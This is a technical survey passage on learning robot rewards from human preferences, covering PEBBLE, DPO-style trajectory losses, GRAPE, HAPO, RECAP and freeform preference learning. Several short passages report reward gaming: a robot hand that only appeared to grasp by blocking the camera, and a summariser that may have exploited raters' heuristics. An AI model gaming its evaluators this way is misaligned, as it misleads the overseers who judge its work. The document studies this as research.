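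The likely reason is that an untrained agent misses most balls, so the early clips contain many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model fitted to them can learn that letting the ball past is bad without learning much about how to score. Once the agent returns every ball, its games no longer resemble the clips that were compared, and the reward model does not penalize a rally that never ends. If someone had still been comparing clips at that stage, a single comparison between a long rally and a winning shot would have pointed to what was missing.

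This result is the best evidence in the 2017 work that new judgements must be collected as the policy changes. It also shows that faults can arise even when the judgements are correct, since the program that gave them made no mistakes. New judgements only catch faults that a viewer can see, though. OpenAI describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

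### Why a robot cannot simply run the same loop

Christiano and colleagues wanted to save human time because simulated experience was cheap. They estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of questions much further would have saved little.

The same training would take much longer on a physical robot, which cannot practise faster than real time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which at 15 steps per second of play is about 926 hours, or 39 days without a break. The computer finished it in roughly a day, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. Running robots in parallel would mean buying and maintaining more machines. Even the backflip's 70 hours would be a long time for a real one-legged robot, which would fall repeatedly as it learned.

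Training on a real robot also requires resetting the scene between attempts. A simulator puts the cup back on the table instantly, but in a laboratory a person has to do it or the robot has to learn to. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) notes that each attempt takes robot time and human attention and causes wear. It gives an example of how to reduce these demands, in which researchers trained a robot hand for more than 60 hours without human resets by choosing tasks that undid one another. Picking an object up, for instance, leaves the scene ready for putting it down, and vice versa. This doesn't work for every task, because some results, such as a broken glass, can't be reversed.

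On-policy learning makes both problems worse because it uses each piece of experience once. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends it mainly for simulation, where experience is easy to collect. One system, for example, trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated robots at once. *WoVR* (2026) argues that on-policy fine-tuning of VLAs on real robots remains impractical because it takes many parallel attempts, repeated resets and constant communication between robot and learner. Off-policy learning instead stores experience and reuses it many times. Even so, QT-Opt, an off-policy system that learned to grasp from camera images, needed months of robot time across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026).

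Learning on a real robot can also be quick. According to *Physical AI*, DayDreamer taught a real four-legged robot to get up and walk in one hour, without resets. It learned a model of how the robot moves and did most of its practice inside that model. But its reward was automatic, so it didn't also have to learn the goal from human comparisons. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) still calls resets and the amount of interaction a central constraint on reinforcement learning with real hardware.

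### Rescoring old experience

Off-policy learning was an obvious way to save robot time, but it clashes with a reward that keeps changing. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found a simple way round this. Their agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a large memory of transitions. Each transition records a situation $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. From these the agent learns a critic $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training pushes the critic towards

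$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated future reward from the next situation onwards. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high $Q$. The equation holds for a transition whichever policy chose the action, so old experience remains useful.

The stored $r$, however, came from the reward model as it was when $r$ was recorded. Suppose an early version gave 0.6 for resting the gripper against a drawer, and a later one, trained on more comparisons, gives 0.1. The critic would keep learning from the old 0.6. PEBBLE therefore rescores the entire buffer whenever the reward model changes, which takes some computation but doesn't require the robot to move again. On a simulated four-legged walker, rescoring improved performance substantially.

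PEBBLE's other addition deals with the first questions. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and two clips of twitching give a person little to choose between. Before anyone answers a question, the agent therefore explores on its own and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th most similar situation in the buffer, so the reward grows with the distance from what the agent has already seen. After 10,000 steps with this reward, the clips show more varied and coherent movement.

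On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, after a program answered 1,400 comparisons per task. With the same number of answers, a reimplementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers needed only 50 comparisons of their own to teach PEBBLE a backflip, compared with 900 in 2017. An agent trained on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score for walking while using only one leg, but training with 200 human comparisons produced a walk on both legs.

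*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists methods that build on PEBBLE by filtering out answers that look mistaken, learning from answers that rate both options as equal, or keeping the questions close to what the current policy does. *UBP2* (2026) adds planning that leans towards actions that could turn out well where its predictions are uncertain. On nine of ten tasks, it reached high success rates earlier than the methods it was compared with.

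### Starting from rewards learned on other tasks

PEBBLE needed a modest number of comparisons to learn walking, but many more to learn to handle objects. Learning to open a drawer in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, took 25,000 comparisons. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, that would take a person between 21 and 35 hours.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number by a factor of 20. Someone who has taught a robot to open windows and drawers should not have to start from nothing with doors. Their method looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which the reward model can adapt quickly to a new task:

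$$\min_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla \mathcal L(\psi, \mathcal D_i),\ \mathcal D_i\big)$$

$\mathcal D_i$ holds the comparisons for earlier task $i$, $\mathcal L$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The inner expression adapts the starting weights to task $i$ with one step. The outer sum measures how well the adapted weights predict each task's comparisons. Minimising it produces a reward model that a few answers can turn into a good model for any of the tasks, rather than one that is good at all of them at once. When new answers arrive, the program returns to the starting weights and adapts them again to everything collected so far.

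After learning from ten earlier tasks, the method solved nearly all of six new ones with one twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE. A program answered the questions in this test, and when people replaced it, they had trouble answering them. The method selected the clips on which its reward models disagreed most, and these often looked identical to a person because they differed only slightly in joint angles. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and included more randomly selected pairs.

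Pretraining the reward on earlier tasks can also hinder learning on a new one. Hejna and Sadigh give the example of a task in which the arm had to close a door. PEBBLE made progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first. The benchmark does not require using the handle, though the door's owner might prefer it.

They also tried the method on a real Franka arm, doing all the learning in simulation and then copying the finished policies to the arm. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the goal, against 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. When it had to push a block to a goal, the remaining distances were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, against 28.0 and 17.3 for PEBBLE. The experiment shows that a policy trained on a learned reward in simulation can transfer to hardware, but not whether the three processes could run on the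 hardware itself.

Another weakness is that most of this research involved few people. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most work on human preferences in robotics gets its answers from a hidden reward function, to save money. These answers aren't affected by fatigue, and they can distinguish between two clips that look the same to a person. Such experiments therefore underestimate how many answers people would have to give.

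A successor, *PrefO2O* (2026), needs no human comparisons on the new task. It learns from comparisons on earlier tasks, then generates its own answers for the new one and gives less weight to those it is less confident about. This saves the most human time, but nobody has judged the behaviour the robot is learning.

### The detour through language models

The method suited language models better than robots, because a model can write another answer in seconds and nobody has to reset anything afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's style. A model trained to summarise with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences, and may have exploited the simple rules of thumb by which people judged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues,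 2020) reported summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. The usual recipe became to imitate good answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed that one can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Researchers have since applied this idea to robots, where its appeal is that a robot can learn from recorded comparisons without having to move.

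### Learning without a separate reward model

Robotics researchers were working on the same simplification at the time. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, started from the equation that PEBBLE uses to train its critic, and turned it round:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

If an action leads to a total reward of 10, and the situation after it is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, the action must have earned 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. For a given policy, the reward can therefore be calculated from the critic, so fitting both is redundant. Inverse preference learning uses this difference as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the critic directly to people's answers, while the policy improves alongside it.

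Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the critic's values can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh added a penalty on large rewards to prevent this. Without the penalty, the score on one walking dataset fell from 59.9 to 4.9, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

The method was tested on eight datasets of recorded simulated behaviour with real human comparisons. It beat Preference Transformer, which uses a large separate reward model, on five of them with less than a tenth of the parameters. It matched or beat a carefully tuned simple reward model on six, and its results varied less between runs. However, the reward implied by the critic shifts as the policy improves, which made training unstable on some datasets.

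Contrastive preference learning goes further and drops the critic as well. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed. Negative regret is the same thing as the advantage under the best policy, $A^*$. They also use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

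$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. The better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it, so the policy's own probabilities can serve as the score. For a preferred clip (marked $+$) and a rejected one (marked $-$), the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\log\,\text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^+_t\mid s^+_t) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^-_t\mid s^-_t)\Big)$$

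Suppose the discounted log-probabilities add up to −3 for the preferred clip and −5 for the rejected one, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Multiplying the difference by $\alpha$ gives 1.0, so the model predicts the person's choice with probability 0.731, as it would if the clips' rewards differed by 1.0. Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, without a reward, critic or trial and error. The zero-point problem also disappears, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, which rules out adding a constant to them. Direct preference optimisation is the special case in which each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same situation, as with two replies to one question.

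With limited data, many policies fit the human comparisons equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number below 1. Raising the probability of the recorded actions in both clips then lowers the loss slightly, which keeps the policy near behaviour that people have seen.

The experiments used six Meta-World tasks and started from recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two clips, the method beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions. When the policy learned from camera images, the results were closer to even. Training from images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. An on-policy method with 3.84 million additional simulation steps did not consistently do better.

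A program produced the answers for these tests by computing regret, which is how the method assumes people choose. The results with human answers are more mixed. With 100 comparisons on one hopping dataset, the method scored 109, while a method with a reward model and a critic scored 89. With 500 comparisons on a walking dataset, it scored 48 and the other method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging by regret. If they are right, the method could also do poorly with a robot's owner who labels that way.

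Learning from recordings avoids the need for robot time during training, but people no longer compare the agent's new behaviour as it learns. The Pong agent went wrong because it optimised an incomplete reward far beyond the play that the comparisons covered. Contrastive preference learning guards against this by staying close to the recordings, but it improves less where the recordings contain nothing good. It also has no separate reward model that people could test before the robot moves. Hejna and colleagues leave a version with continuing human feedback to future work.

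### Saving the difficult questions for people

More recent work keeps the reward model but uses a second model to label most of the comparisons. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a system built on PEBBLE. ROVED uses an embedding model, which turns images and text into vectors that lie close together when their meanings match. A clip scores higher the more closely its camera images match a description such as "open the door", and the clip with the higher total is labeled as preferred.

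These scores alone were too crude to train the arm, so ROVED checks each of the embedding model's answers against the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives the answer a reasonable probability, ROVED accepts it. If the probability is below one in a thousand, ROVED treats the answer as wrong and reverses it. It sends a selection of the cases in between to a more reliable judge, either a person or a large VLM, and also uses the judge's answers to improve the embedding model.

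On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer answers from the reliable judge. When the researchers reused an embedding model that had already adapted to a related task, 2,500 answers were as effective as 25,000. The embedding model is also faster than a large VLM, taking under a hundredth of a second per answer instead of about five seconds. Machine judges also have to be adapted as the policy improves. When the researchers stopped adapting the embedding model, the arm's success rate rose at first and later fell, because the embedding model's answers fitted the improving policy less and less.

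*SPEAR* (2026) uses a VLM to label preferences, but only for pairs that the VLM can probably tell apart. This is sensible given that the VLM can miss visual details, though the skipped pairs may include a careful grasp and one that is about to slip. ROVED has a related weakness. It sends a pair to a person when the embedding model and the reward model give different labels, but the reward model was trained largely on the embedding model's labels. If both models have learned to treat a gripper near the handle as an open door, their labels will match and the pair will never be sent to a person.

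## Fine-tuning robot foundation policies on preferences

Most of the agents described so far used small networks, and each learned a single task. A pretrained VLA can already fold a shirt or plug in a cable some of the time. Post-training has to make the VLA's good attempts more frequent without erasing the rest of what it learned.

Developers have two main ways to use judged behaviour to improve a VLA. Direct preference training raises the probability of the actions in preferred attempts and lowers the probability of those in rejected ones. The policy learns from failures as well as successes and needs no extra input once trained. But this method requires the policy's action probabilities, which many newer VLAs don't readily provide. Score conditioning instead adds a score to the policy's input. The policy learns by imitating both good and bad attempts, each labelled with its score, and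 the operator enters a high score when the robot is deployed. This works with almost any policy that can learn by imitation, but someone has to decide which scores to enter.

### From one action to a whole trajectory

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early example of direct preference training on a VLA. It extended direct preference optimisation from single language-model responses to robot trajectories.

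The single-step version begins with a trade-off. The policy should earn a high reward but stay close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which here is the VLA after ordinary imitation learning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,[r(o,a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

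$$\pi^*(a\mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,\exp\!\big(r(o,a)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(o)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(o,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)} + \beta\log Z(o)$$

An action's reward therefore follows from how much more often the best policy takes it than the reference policy does. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both actions respond to the same observation, $\log Z(o)$ is the same for both, so it cancels and the policy can learn directly from the comparison.

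GRAPE puts a whole trajectory $\tau$ in place of the single action. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The responses don't depend on which policy is in charge, so they cancel in the ratio. The logarithm then turns the product over actions into a sum, and the loss for a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$ is

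$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\log\,\text{logistic}\Big(\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^+_t\mid o^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+_t\mid o^+_t)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a^-_t\mid o^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-_t\mid o^-_t)}\Big)$$

This loss resembles that of contrastive preference learning, except that it takes every probability relative to the reference policy's and does not discount later steps. Both trajectories must start from the same state and follow the same instruction for the $Z$ terms to cancel.

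Suppose two attempts each last three steps. Training has raised the probabilities of the actions in the preferred attempt from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40, which makes the attempt 1.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 1.8 times as likely as under the reference policy. The probabilities in the rejected attempt have fallen from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, which makes it 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 times as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the difference inside the brackets is $\log 1.8 - \log 0.6 = \log 3$, or 1.099. The predicted probability of the preference is therefore 0.75, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.288.

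The next update acts on all six log-probabilities with the same strength, 0.25. If the rejected attempt failed only because the gripper opened too early at the end, training also discourages the two good movements before it. Other pairs can correct this when the same movements appear in preferred attempts, but that takes more data, and a real attempt has hundreds of steps rather than three.

Extending the derivation from one action to a trajectory also involves an approximation. The formula for $\pi^*$ shifts probability towards good trajectories, including those that went well because a cup happened not to slip. A policy can't control such chance events, so the derivation is exact only when the same actions always have the same effects.

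### Where GRAPE's preferences come from

Nobody compares clips in GRAPE. A program gives each trajectory a score, ranks the attempts at a task, and pairs each of the top $m$ with each of the bottom $m$, which makes $m^2$ comparisons. The score has three parts:

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\tau) + \lambda_2 \prod_i e^{-C_i(\tau)} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}(\tau)$$

The last part is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The middle part depends on a cost $C_i$ for each stage of the task. A VLM divides the task into stages such as grasping and placing, a vision model marks key points on the objects, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. A cost function might, for example, penalize passing too close to an obstacle. If the stage costs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, they add up to 1.0, and the middle part is $e^{-1.0} = 0.37$. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each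 part counts.

The first part is the log-probability of the trajectory under the policy, which favours what the robot already tends to do. It also tends to favour short attempts, because each additional action multiplies the trajectory's probability by a number below one.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the score by fine-tuning OpenVLA in a simulated benchmark. The full score gave an average success rate of 43.1%. Leaving out the policy's own probability reduced this to 38.6%, leaving out the stage costs to 36.8%, and leaving out task success to 34.4%. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave 34.6%, so the program's choice of successes and failures mattered.

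The real-robot evaluation covered 300 trials across 30 tasks, many with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions. GRAPE's average success rate was 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for OpenVLA fine-tuned by imitation on the same data and 39.3% for OpenVLA trained with the single-step loss. On familiar tasks, the rates were 67.5%, 45% and 50%, respectively.

The cost functions also let a developer emphasise one quality over others, though this can make another quality worse. With a stricter threshold for collisions, the real robot's collision rate fell from 53% to 30%, and its success rate rose from 35% to 54%. With a stricter threshold for path length, attempts shortened from 142 steps to 126, but the collision rate rose to 58%. No person judged the attempts, so whether collisions counted depended on a cost function that a language model wrote.

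Some work uses the preference loss without any judgement of quality. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) draws the path of the coming movement onto the camera image and treats the recorded movement as preferred and a movement from another recording as rejected. This trains the VLA to rely more on the image, and it raised OpenVLA's average success on a simulated benchmark by about 3%. The pairs don't show which of two plausible attempts a person would prefer.

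### Learning from the moment a person steps in

GRAPE needs pairs of attempts from the same starting state, which are easy to get in a simulator but hard on a real robot. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for such pairs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. Their method, action preference optimisation (now called HAPO), learns from a person who watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

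One obstacle to using language-model methods on a vision-language-action model (VLA) is that physical interaction is irreversible. Once an arm has knocked over a cup, nobody can record what a better action would have done at exactly that moment.

The other obstacle is that token probabilities don't necessarily reflect the size of a movement error. Like RT-2, OpenVLA predicts motor commands as numbered bins. If the correct bin is 100, choosing bin 101 moves the arm almost correctly, while choosing bin 200 sends it far off. The two mistakes can still look equally bad when measured by the probability of the correct token.

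To deal with irreversibility, HAPO marks single actions as desirable or undesirable. The human corrections and the expert demonstrations are desirable, and the ten steps before the person took over are undesirable. For each action, let $\rho = \log \pi(a\mid o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)$ be the change in its log-probability since training began. Training maximises

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\ \text{logistic}(\rho - z) & \text{if the action is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\ \text{logistic}(z - \rho) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

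where $z$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. Desirable actions have to become more likely by more than this general drift, and undesirable ones less likely. The idea comes from a language-model method called KTO, which uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in place of comparisons.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ deal with the token mismatch. The program converts the predicted token back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. It then divides by the total distance in the batch to get a share $w$, and sets

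$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are constants. A desirable action counts for more the further the policy is from reproducing it. An undesirable one counts for more the closer the policy still comes to repeating it.

On four simulated tasks, with 50 recorded interactions per task, HAPO raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 48%. Training with GRAPE's loss gave 41.5%, and KTO without the new weights gave 43.5%. Imitating the corrections together with the original demonstrations gave 39%, slightly worse than no further training. After training on scenes with altered positions, backgrounds or textures, the policy trained by imitation also got worse at the original tasks, with success falling from 39.3% to 30.7%, while HAPO's rose to 45.3%.

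In the real-robot test, the robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick. After 20 interactions with human corrections, its success rate rose from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when the stick was in new positions. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a 20-point rise is four more successes.

HAPO depends on when the operator reacts. At the 20 actions per second of the real-robot demonstrations, the ten steps labeled undesirable last half a second. An operator who takes longer than that to notice a bad grasp may leave the mistake out of those steps, and a nervous operator may cause half a second of good movement to be labeled undesirable.

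### When the policy has no readable probabilities

HAPO was built for VLAs that predict tokens. Many newer VLAs, including π0 and its successors, generate movement by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and, at each step, adjusts them in a direction that a network computes, until they form a short sequence of motor commands. The losses above require the probability of a particular movement, and flow matching provides no simple way to compute it.

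As a substitute, *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly the network predicts the adjustments that lead to a given movement, and treats a smaller error as a higher probability. It also fixes a weakness in the preference loss. In the example above, the preferred attempt became 1.8 times as likely and the rejected one 0.6 times. If the factors were 0.6 and 0.2, their ratio would still be 3 and the loss still 0.288, although the preferred attempt would now be less likely than before training. The lost probability goes to movements that appear in neither recording, so a robot may make one that nobody has seen. To prevent this, FlowPRO adds a penalty for departing far from the reference policy in either direction, and a term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred movement.

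Wu and colleagues also found a way to collect true pairs on a real robot. When the robot is about to fail, the operator rewinds it to a point just before the mistake. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so that the operator can put the objects back and then demonstrate the right movement. The robot's error and the human correction therefore start from the same state. The method requires a scene that can be restored, so it works for a misplaced pen cap but not for spilled coffee. In tests on four two-armed tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, FlowPRO had a higher success rate than training with GRAPE's loss, imitating the corrections or using a score-conditioned policy.

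Preferences can also guide a VLA without changing its weights. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) pairs each human correction with the movement the policy would have made at that moment, which the policy generates but the robot never carries out. It fits a Bradley–Terry score to these pairs and uses the score to steer the frozen policy as it generates new movements. On four connector-insertion tasks, the robot succeeded in 181 of 200 attempts with steering and 138 without it. Fine-tuning the whole policy to imitate the corrections gave 169 successes. The method assumes that the person's movement was always better than the generated one, although no one saw the generated one carried out.

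### Telling the policy how each attempt went

Score conditioning avoids the probability problem because the policy learns only by imitation. The best-known example is RECAP, the training recipe behind Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$. To train it, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let the robot attempt a task, have people label each attempt as a success or a failure rather than compare attempts, and let an operator take over during some attempts to correct mistakes.

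A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs one point, and a failure costs a large fixed amount. The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 100 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The robot has done 60 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10. If the second prediction had been 70 instead, the advantage would be −20.

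RECAP reduces the advantage to one bit. The VLA's input contains the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, each given its label. When the policy runs, its input always contains "Advantage: positive". RECAP automatically labels human corrections positive, assuming that experts correct well. Amin and colleagues accept that this is only roughly true, since taking over disrupts the attempt and even experts vary in quality.

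The recipe more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong at first. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Two other methods of training the policy on the same laundry data, one of them based on estimated action probabilities, did much worse.

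These results are stronger, and on longer tasks, than any reported for the comparison-based methods. They also show how well a plain outcome label can work when people can agree on what counts as success. But the researchers merged the raters' judgements on several measures of quality into a single success label, and the value function ranks successful attempts only by speed. An attempt that bangs a plate down therefore scores higher than one that sets it down gently half a second later, unless the raters count the bang as a failure.

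In simulated experiments reported in *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA also moved less smoothly after reinforcement learning on success alone than after imitation learning. Its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.374 to 0.402 metres per second cubed. People can see and dislike jerky motion, but a label of success or failure doesn't record it.

RECAP still needs people to label outcomes, intervene, and reset the scene. Its exploration is also limited, because the robot discovers new behaviour only through randomness in its own policy or through human corrections.

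### Judging speed, care and hygiene separately

Comparisons can capture qualities that an outcome label misses, but people are usually asked which attempt was better overall, so they have to combine those qualities into one judgment. Suppose one robot plates a slice of toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may answer differently depending on whether they think first of hygiene or of the dropped toast, and neither answer is a mistake.

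*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators choose which qualities to judge. An annotator watches two full attempts side by side, writes down qualities such as "speed" or "hygiene" and, for each one, picks the better attempt or marks the two as equal. The annotator can therefore prefer one attempt for its speed and the other for its care.

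The reward model is a VLM with four billion parameters that receives the name of a quality as text, along with images from two cameras. Because the name is text, the model can relate "fast" to "speed" without anyone fixing a vocabulary beforehand. It produces a score $g$ for the attempt up to each sampled moment and adds these up:

$$r(\tau\mid l) = \sum_i g(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

Here $l$ is the name of the quality and $o_{1:i}$ are the observations so far. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each quality separately and adds the losses:

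$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k \log\,\text{logistic}\big(r(\tau^+_k\mid l_k) - r(\tau^-_k\mid l_k)\big)$$

where $\tau^+_k$ is the attempt that the annotator preferred on quality $l_k$.

To train the policy, the researchers choose a handful of qualities that represent what the annotators wrote. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on each quality. As in the 2017 system, the program rescales the scores, here to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each quality. If the average speed score is 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a speed score of 7 becomes 1.5. The instruction to the VLA includes all the rescaled scores, so "put the toast in the plate" is accompanied by scores for speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and plating. The policy, a fine-tuned π0.5, learns to produce the recorded actions given the instruction and scores. An operator can later ask for high scores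 on everything, or change the balance between qualities, without retraining. Over several rounds, the robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and the reward model and policy train again.

The four real-world tasks used a single Franka arm. The arm had to set a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery; fold a pair of shorts three times; move toast from a tray to a plate; and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator chose. The table below gives each method's success rate on each task over 20 attempts.

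| Task | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | One overall comparison per pair | Freeform preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate the toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold the shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into the chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. The bowl task raises this average because a policy with a single score has no input for specifying a particular bowl. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%, which is still a large difference.

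The larger number of judgements does not fully explain the improvement. On the toast task, annotators made about 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, roughly five per pair, using 41 different labels. For the middle column, annotators compared enough extra pairs to give a similar number of overall judgements, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have cost too much. The policy trained on those overall judgements still plated the toast in only 10% of attempts. Each separate judgement also took less time than an overall one, by a factor of about 1.85, because most of the effort went into watching the videos. Five separate judgements on one pair therefore take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall one.

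Torne and colleagues tested the separate scores more closely on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm had to put a loaf of bread and then a can into the right containers without dropping them, and few demonstrations did everything right. Freeform preference learning succeeded in 84% of attempts and overall comparisons in 79%, a difference within the margin of error. A policy conditioned on advantage, as in RECAP, succeeded in 17%, because successes were too rare to learn much from. That policy was a small reimplementation without a pretrained VLA, and they did not run it on the real tasks, so the result doesn't show which method is better for a real robot.

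In the other simulated task, the arm had to place a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. The demonstrations contained fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, a combination absent from the demonstrations, the policy placed the nut in 253 steps on average, compared with 396 for the policy trained on overall comparisons. The same policy was just as reliable when asked for the left peg instead. The networks in both simulated tasks received numbers instead of text, so these results support keeping the scores separate but provide no evidence about naming qualities in words.

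Most of the experiments gave annotators less freedom than the method's name suggests. Annotators wrote their own qualities for the toast task, but the researchers set the list in advance for the main versions of the other three real tasks. In an iterative version of the shorts task, the judgements shifted as the robot improved, from whether each fold happened at all to wrinkles and alignment.

Human comparisons are still expensive, and each policy works with a fixed list of qualities. Someone also has to choose which scores to request, a step Torne and colleagues would like to automate. Choosing is hard because a request for both extreme speed and extreme care may describe an attempt unlike any in the data, leaving the policy with no example to follow. The reward models here were for particular tasks, but other developers are building ones to share across many tasks and robots.

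### Peeling with a knife

A good peel is hard to define, even though people can easily recognise one. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a knife, first by imitation from 50 to 200 demonstrations and then with human judgements. Their policy is a smaller network rather than a VLA, but the way they judged peels is relevant to both.

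One expert scored each peel from 0 to 9 for its overall look and labelled its thickness twice per second, using six categories. These are ratings rather than comparisons, but a single expert with a fixed rubric and reference pictures may apply them fairly consistently. The reward model fitted to these ratings ranked more than 90% of pairs of new examples in the same order as the expert did.

The researchers then froze the policy and trained a small second network to add corrections to its movements. The training gave more weight to recorded actions with high scores. Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. Each condition had five attempts, so the gain on apples is two more successful peels, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The average quality score rose more clearly, from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples.

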